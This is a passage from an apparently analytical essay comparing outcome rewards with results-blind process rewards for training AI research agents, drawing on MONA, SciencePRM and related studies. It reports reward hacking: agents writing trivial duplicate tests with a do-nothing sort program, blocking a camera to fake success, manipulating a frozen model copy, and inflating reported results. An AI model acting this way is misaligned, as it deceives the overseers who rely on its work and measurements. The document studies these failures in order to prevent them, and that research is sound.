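With p = 0.5 and k = 20, one success raises the score only to 0.52. If the agent tests the idea 60 times and it works 45 times, the score rises to 0.69, and 75% of the evidence behind it (60/80) comes from the agent's own results. An agent may well repeat itself this much, as the model in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* did when it converged on two ideas. A judge updated after every round would soon reflect little more than how those two ideas had scored.

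If the judge learns from an agent's own results, those results can raise the reward for the agent's later proposals, which reintroduces outcome reward. Each study may still meet the strict definition, since its score is fixed before it runs, but over the whole of training the agent gets more reward when its ideas work. The effect is stronger when more of the judge's evidence comes from the agent and when the agent proposes similar ideas more often. It would be slight if the agent supplied 50 of 10,000 varied studies, and nearly as strong as direct outcome reward in the example of the two repeated ideas.

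This delayed form of outcome reward gives an agent less incentive to exaggerate its results than the ordinary kind does. An agent that reports only its best run has already received its score by the time the judge learns from that report, so the refreshed judge reinforces later proposals of the same idea rather than the report itself. The agent would have a direct incentive to exaggerate only if training also credited the earlier report with those later rewards, as it might in a long project where the agent makes many proposals. Exaggeration still does harm, because the judge will come to prefer the kinds of ideas whose results are easiest to inflate. Someone other than the agent should therefore repeat the experiments before the judge learns from them.

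A developer can use the new evidence without rewarding any agent for its own results by training a fresh copy of the starting model with the refreshed judge. The new agent then learns from what the old one tried. This requires another full round of agent training each time the judge changes.

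## What results-blind reward would cost in capability

A judge can replace some of the information that a results-blind reward leaves out, but not all of it. The capability cost is how much worse an agent's research becomes because of what is missing. To measure it, a developer would train two agents from the same model at equal expense. Favourable results would raise the reward of one agent but not of the other. The cost is then

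cost = Q(outcome reward) − Q(results-blind reward)

where Q is the quality of each agent's research on new problems, as measured by someone other than the agents.

Q can't be the reward from training, because an agent that learned to exaggerate its results would score well on it. The comparison also has to hold spending constant rather than the number of ideas. Testing an idea with an experiment usually costs far more than reading it, so a developer who skips the experiments can train on many more ideas for the same money, and could end up with a more capable agent.

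### Ten tested ideas or a hundred untested ones

A selection model like the one used earlier for a weak judge shows when the extra ideas make up for the missing results. If the developer picks the best of n ideas by a score whose correlation with quality is r, the expected quality of that idea, in standard deviations above the agent's average, is

r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for ten ideas and 2.51 for a hundred.

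Running an idea gives the developer a fairly good but imperfect score, because results vary by chance and a benchmark measures only part of an idea's value. Suppose r is 0.8 for ideas the developer has run, and that running ten ideas costs as much as having a judge read a hundred.

| How the developer scores ideas | Number of ideas | r | Expected quality of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running them | 10 | 0.8 | 1.23 |
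| A good judge | 100 | 0.6 | 1.51 |
| A weak judge | 100 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Judging ideas and running them do equally well when the judge's correlation, r, is 1.23/2.51, or about 0.49. A judge with that correlation would pick the better of two random ideas about 66% of the time. The judge that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on published results was right 77% of the time on ideas from conference papers and 63.6% of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas, so its correlation could be above or below 0.49. This comparison is rough because their pairs were not random draws from one agent's ideas.

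Picking a single winner also wastes most of the scores, whereas training uses all of them. Suppose the developer wants the agent to learn which of two kinds of idea is better. If the errors in the scores are random, the precision of that comparison is proportional to r√n. Ten runs give 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.5, and a hundred readings give 10r, so the judge now needs an r of only 0.25 to match the runs. Even the weak judge's scores would train the agent better than the runs would. But if the judge consistently overrates one kind of idea, reading more proposals won't correct the bias.

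A developer who keeps results out of the reward can still use them to choose which of the agent's ideas to adopt. For the same money as before, a weak judge could read fifty ideas and the developer could run the five it rates highest. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the noise in the experiments, the best of those five would have an expected quality of about 1.4, better than either method alone. This recovers some of the lost capability each time someone uses the agent, although the agent learns nothing from it.

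### Why the judge gets worse as training goes on

The model treats r as fixed, but training against a judge lowers it. One reason is that the agent's ideas become more alike in quality. If training halved the standard deviation of quality while the good judge's errors stayed the same size, the judge's r would fall from 0.6 to about 0.35. The r for results would also fall, from 0.8 to 0.55, which is a smaller proportional drop. The judge's best pick from a hundred ideas would then be 0.44 above the agent's new average, and the best of ten tested ideas would be 0.43 above it. The judge would therefore lose almost all of its lead even if the agent had not learned to fool it.

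The agent will probably also learn what the judge overrates, which lowers r further. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a training schedule designed to address this problem. A model trains against a proxy judge until further training starts to make its work worse by the experts' standard. Experts then comment on the work in words, the developer updates the judge to reflect their comments, and training resumes. With this schedule, Qwen3-8B achieved all of the available improvement with a third of the usual expert samples, and about 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. Judges trained only on the experts' numerical scores were much less robust.

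Experts could do the same for research plans without seeing any results, so the reward would stay results-blind. They would catch padding and false claims, but they couldn't correct errors they share with the judge about which ideas work.

An r of 0.8 for outcome reward assumes that the agent measures its results fairly. If training teaches it to report its best run or neglect the baseline, the correlation between reported results and real quality will fall as well. Which of the two correlations falls faster probably depends on how easy the results are to fake and how often someone checks them.

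The model also treats ideas as independent, whereas real projects build on earlier ones. It assumes that the quality of ideas is normally distributed, although a few exceptional ideas may account for most of the value in research. And it ignores what an agent can learn about method from a judge but not from a result alone.

### When scoring the process leaves the best choice unchanged

In theory, a developer can sometimes add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best. The standard method is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The developer assigns each stage of a task a number called its potential, such as a judge's estimate of the odds of success. Each step earns a bonus equal to the change in potential. The potential at the end of the task is always zero.

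Suppose the estimate is 0.3 when a project starts. One agent runs a careful pilot that raises it to 0.6, so it earns +0.3 for the pilot and −0.6 when the project ends. Another runs a careless pilot that lowers the estimate to 0.1, so it earns −0.2 and then −0.1. Every project gets the same total, −0.3, so adding these bonuses to an outcome reward can't change which behaviour earns the most, however bad the judge's estimates are. The bonuses only give the agent earlier feedback on which steps look promising.

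The guarantee does not help a developer who wants to drop the outcome reward, because without that reward every possible behaviour would earn −0.3 and the agent would have no incentive to choose one over another.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a more general condition. It proves that the best behaviour under a process reward is guaranteed to be the best for the final outcome exactly when, at every point in the task, each action that the process reward ranks first is also one of the best for the outcome. The ranking must include the rewards from later steps.

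A judge can meet this condition by ranking the choices correctly, even if its values are inaccurate. Suppose an agent can repeat a pilot, scale up its experiment or give up on the idea, and these choices lead to eventual success 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A judge who values them at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 is far from the true probabilities but still steers the agent to the best choice. If the judge instead values them at 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, it is much more accurate, but the agent will scale up and lower its chance of success by ten percentage points. If every value is within ε of the true probability, the agent loses at most 2ε on any one choice.

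Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task where an agent has to identify a hidden target. The agent can consult tools that differ in price and reliability, and it earns more for a correct answer if it has spent less. The task is small enough for the best strategy to be calculated. Models trained on the final outcome behaved most like that strategy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call behaved most like a rule based only on the value of the next call. A third group, which received step rewards designed to preserve the right order, stayed close to the best strategy.

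The team then varied how much credit each action received for later progress. As this share rose, the models moved from the short-sighted rule towards the best strategy, crossing over between 0.5 and 0.7. In the team's test situations, the rewards stopped violating the condition when the share was between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising it further made almost no difference. Outcome and one-step rewards had similar effects on a small pretrained language model that read plain-English descriptions of the tools.

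These tasks are tiny compared with research. The step rewards also depended on what each tool call had revealed, so they weren't results-blind. But the experiment isolates one way that rewarding steps can reduce capability, which is by judging them on their immediate value. A judge who did this would teach an agent to skip calibrating an instrument, even if the calibration would make the next measurement decisive.

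### Whether outcomes are too coarse to learn from

Supporters of process scoring often argue that a single verdict at the end of a long task contains too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this disadvantage is smaller than it seems. They consider a learner that sees many recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. The learner can look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then train on those as if someone had marked every step. The error in estimating how well a policy will do is at most proportional to

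H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of attempts and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures how poorly the recorded attempts cover the steps the new policy would take, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The error grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially as earlier analyses suggested it might.

Polynomial growth can still require many more attempts. Going from 4 steps to 16 multiplies H^(3/2) by eight, so keeping the same guarantee would take 64 times as many attempts. That may be practical for mathematics problems but not for studies that take a week. The theorem also assumes that the recorded attempts include the steps a good policy would take, and an agent that almost never has a good idea would not produce such records.

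The step rewards in this theorem are true rewards that add up to the outcome, not a judge's opinions. The result therefore removes one argument for process scoring but does not show how a results-blind judge would compare. If anything, it suggests that results-blind reward would sacrifice more capability where data are plentiful, because a developer could then extract step-by-step lessons from the outcomes themselves. Jia and colleagues also prove that a good reward for a step is how much the step improves on what some existing policy would have achieved from the same point. Calculating this exactly requires outcomes, but a judge could try to estimate it.

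### What MONA gained and gave up

MONA, the Google DeepMind training method based on approval of single steps, comes closer to a direct test. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, so for an action a in situation s it maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. It can come from people, another model, a prediction market or a research project to evaluate the plan, as long as nobody bases it on what happened after the agent acted.

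MONA's reward is not quite results-blind, because r(s, a) can depend on the immediate result of an action. In the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model marked the agent's tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the reward for the agent's program was mainly the share of those tests it passed. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning gave the same rewards for the same work, and differed only in that MONA gave the earlier test-writing step no credit for the program's score.

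Both agents improved at first, but after about 500 training steps the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents received less training reward than ordinary ones but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

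Results-blind reward therefore left the model more capable than outcome reward did, though on a task chosen for its flawed reward. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve. The experiment shows that outcome reward can reduce capability when agents can influence the measurement, but it can't show how often this happens in research.

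In the second experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when a box went in, but the agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then scoring with both. The approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. In the released data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA agents never cheated and did it as intended 99.9% of the time.

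Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval. MONA agents then performed the task less consistently, and the noisier the approval, the more future steps the training had to include before the agent succeeded. Including too many brought the cheating back, but even with a lot of noise, agents did well without cheating in a middle range. With no approval at all, agents had to look further ahead to learn the task. These results are encouraging for imperfect judges, but random noise is the easiest kind of error to tolerate, and a research judge has no perfect policy to start from.

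### Letting outcomes back into the approval

A developer might try to improve the approval by checking where each step leads, but this brought the cheating back in another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. They had a frozen copy of the model complete the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as approval for that step. The agent soon learned to write its first step in a way that influenced the copy.

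The team expects safety to decline gradually as approval depends more on outcomes. In the first option it lists, an overseer asks whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. The next options base approval on predictions of the step's value, then predictions from a more powerful forecaster, then simulated outcomes. The last uses real outcomes, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning.

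Farquhar and colleagues point out that a more powerful forecaster may correctly predict that a trick will earn a high score, but its prediction may not show that it is a trick. A judge trained on results resembles this forecaster. If it were trained on published gains, it could learn, for example, that studies with poorly tuned baselines report larger improvements. It would then give high marks to plans with such baselines, and the agent would learn to propose them even though the judge never saw the agent's results.

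### How large MONA's cost could be

Farquhar and colleagues write that "there may be a performance cost" and that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. They introduce it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but they don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still catch and fix most cheating.

They also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy, and so loses no capability, if the approval correctly reflects how well that policy would do after each step. If the approval correctly reflects how well a particular expert would do, the agent performs at least as well as that expert. Suppose an expert would finish a project successfully 30% of the time after one pilot and 50% of the time after another, but usually runs the first out of habit. The agent would learn to run the second.

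The proof and Byrnes's prediction that an agent trained on approval could do much worse than its judge reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. The proof assumes that the judge knows their own chances of success after any step the agent might take, including steps they would never have considered. Byrnes doubts that a judge could know this without redoing much of the project. How much capability an agent loses therefore depends on how well experts can predict their own success from an unfamiliar starting point. A developer could measure this by giving experts half-finished projects, recording their forecasts and letting them continue.

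*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's follow-up study of the grid task, replaces the perfect approval with a learned judge. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to proper behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

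The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% is mostly due to short training rather than a large loss of capability from results-blind reward. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges both problems and suggests that the hard part of MONA will be building judges good enough to teach the task.

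### Validity checks in computational biology

*SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford class project, is closer to real scientific work. Ma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to analyse gene activity data by writing and running Python code. The tasks ranged from counting cells that pass quality filters to finding genes whose activity differs between groups. An answer was correct if it matched the result of a fixed, standard analysis.

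Ma compared rewards for the correct answer with rewards that also scored each step. The execution-only version checked that the code ran, used the data and produced output. The validity version added six rules about method, such as correcting for testing thousands of genes at once. Another version replaced the rules with a small language model trained to judge validity. The table shows the percentage of 24 separate tasks that each agent solved, averaged over three training runs.

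| Reward | Before training | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 12.5 | 55.6 | 38.9 |
| With execution checks | 22.2 | 50.0 | 20.8 |
| With validity rules | 26.4 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| With a learned validity judge | 15.3 | 52.8 | 36.1 |

Checking validity worked better than checking only that the code ran. The agent trained on the learned judge's scores did best at step 20 in all three runs, then lost nearly 17 points by step 60. Ma attributes the drop to the agent over-optimising those scores, which the selection model would predict if r falls during training. But the agent trained only on correct answers lost about as much, so over-optimising the judge's scores may not fully explain the drop.

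The project doesn't measure the cost of results-blind reward, because every version kept the reward for a correct final answer. Final scores from training with the learned judge and from training with reward for correct answers alone differ by less than one task out of 24, and the agents started from different levels. The step scores were added up, so a longer analysis could earn more than an equally sound short one. Ma had planned potential-based shaping, but dropped it because the bonuses would cancel out when group-relative training subtracts the average.

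Still, the project shows one way that process scores can reduce the loss in capability. When all six attempts at a hard task gave the wrong answer, they received the same outcome reward, so the agent could not learn from the differences between them. The agent rewarded only for correct answers learned from only about 37 of its 60 updates, while agents with working step scores learned from all 60. On 41 tasks from another test, where a language model marked the quality of the analysis, agents trained with the execution or validity scores satisfied 45–52% of the criteria. The agent rewarded only for correct answers satisfied 25%, and the untrained model satisfied 22%.

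Ma also used the validity judge to pick the best of eight finished analyses. A random pick was correct 18% of the time, the judge's pick 46%, and the best possible pick 67%. The judge therefore achieved 57% of the possible gain, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.57 in the selection model. But almost all of the gain came from the shorter tasks. On the longest ones, the judge improved success by only three percentage points.

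These tasks also favour process scoring more than research would, because the right answer was whatever the standard analysis produced.

### Where trials are cheap, slow or impossible

The likely loss of capability depends on how many ideas a developer can afford to run. The table extends the selection model to other prices, with a budget that always covers a judge reading a hundred ideas. The last column shows how good the judge must be to choose ideas as well as running them would.

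| Ideas the developer could run instead | Expected quality of the best, with r = 0.8 | Judge's break-even r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | Anything above 0 |

Trials require the fewest resources for problems such as making a program faster on a graphics chip. On these problems, withholding reward for results would probably reduce capability a lot, because a judge would have to be almost as accurate as the measurement to replace it. The design of the outcome reward also matters, since simple versions trained agents to repeat a few safe ideas. The advantage of rewarding results can disappear if an agent can manipulate the measurement, as in MONA's test-writing task.

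Many machine-learning studies are in the middle, because researchers test ideas on small models but want to use them on large ones. Suppose small-scale results correlate at only 0.5 with full-scale success. Ten small tests would then produce an idea with an expected quality of 0.77, and a judge would need a correlation of only about 0.31 to match that. Small tests may be especially misleading for an idea such as growing a small model into a large one, because the benefit depends on size. In studies like these, results-blind reward could make agents either less or more capable.

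When trials take years, as in drug development, rewarding outcomes directly is impractical because a developer can't wait that long for each update. The realistic alternatives to a results-blind reward are a judge trained on results or a faster measurement that stands in for the outcome. Both introduce errors, so a results-blind reward would probably produce an agent only slightly less capable than these alternatives would, though that agent may not be very good.

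No one can rerun a country's history under a different economic policy, and many experiments on people would be unethical. Where a trial can't be run, there is no outcome reward to give, so withholding it doesn't make the agent less capable. But a judge may still be unable to train a capable agent in such fields, because with few results to learn from, it may have little research judgement to pass on.

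The judge's rules can reduce capability further. Heath warns that an overseer of automated experiments who checks only compliance with a registered plan "may be too restrictive to discover anything". This is a conjecture, but a rubric that penalises every departure from the plan would discourage an agent from following up a surprising result. Requiring the agent to label such work as exploratory instead would avoid this problem.

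### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the rewards directly on whether an agent's new ideas work. A suitable experiment would start with copies of one model, so that all of them had the same earlier outcome training, and divide them into three arms:

- **Outcome reward.** The developer runs each idea and pays for measured success, using a version of the reward that favours excellent ideas over safe ones.
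- **Process score.** A judge marks the reasoning, design and conduct of each study without giving credit for a favourable result.
- **Results-trained judge.** A judge fitted to other people's past studies scores each idea before anyone runs it, and the developer never updates it on the agent's results.

Each arm would get the same amount of computing. For outcome reward, that includes running the ideas, and for the other two it includes building and operating the judge. This would measure how much capability a developer with a fixed budget would lose without outcome reward. A second version of the experiment could instead give every arm the same number of ideas, which would show how much of that loss comes from the quality of the feedback.

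After training, each agent would propose ideas for problems not used in training. Another team would then implement every idea without knowing which agent proposed it, and compare each one with an equally well-tuned baseline. Running only the ideas that looked promising would reintroduce the judge's errors. The team would have to define success beforehand. It would also have to use a separate set of problems to choose when to stop training each agent, because a comparison like Ma's could give different results at step 20 and step 60.

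The experiment would have to be large. Suppose half of the ideas from one arm work and 60% of those from another do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need to run about 390 ideas from each arm, or 1,170 across all three arms. To detect a difference of five points instead of ten, it would need about 1,560 from each.

Even these numbers hold only if the ideas are independent, and ideas for the same problem are not. If the agents proposed ten ideas per problem and the results within a problem had a correlation of 0.1, the team would need 1.9 times as many ideas, or about 740 per arm. It would also have to train several agents in each arm, since one lucky training run could otherwise decide the result.

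People could hardly run the final test by hand. In Si and colleagues' study of 43 ideas, each idea took an average of 103 hours, so even 1,170 ideas would take about 120,000 hours. But the automated system that Si's team later built tested each pretraining idea in 25 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, 1,170 ideas would need about 3,900 GPU-hours, much less than the 29,000 that the team's reinforcement learning could have used on that problem. For small machine-learning studies, then, the final test would be feasible, and training the agents would take most of the compute.
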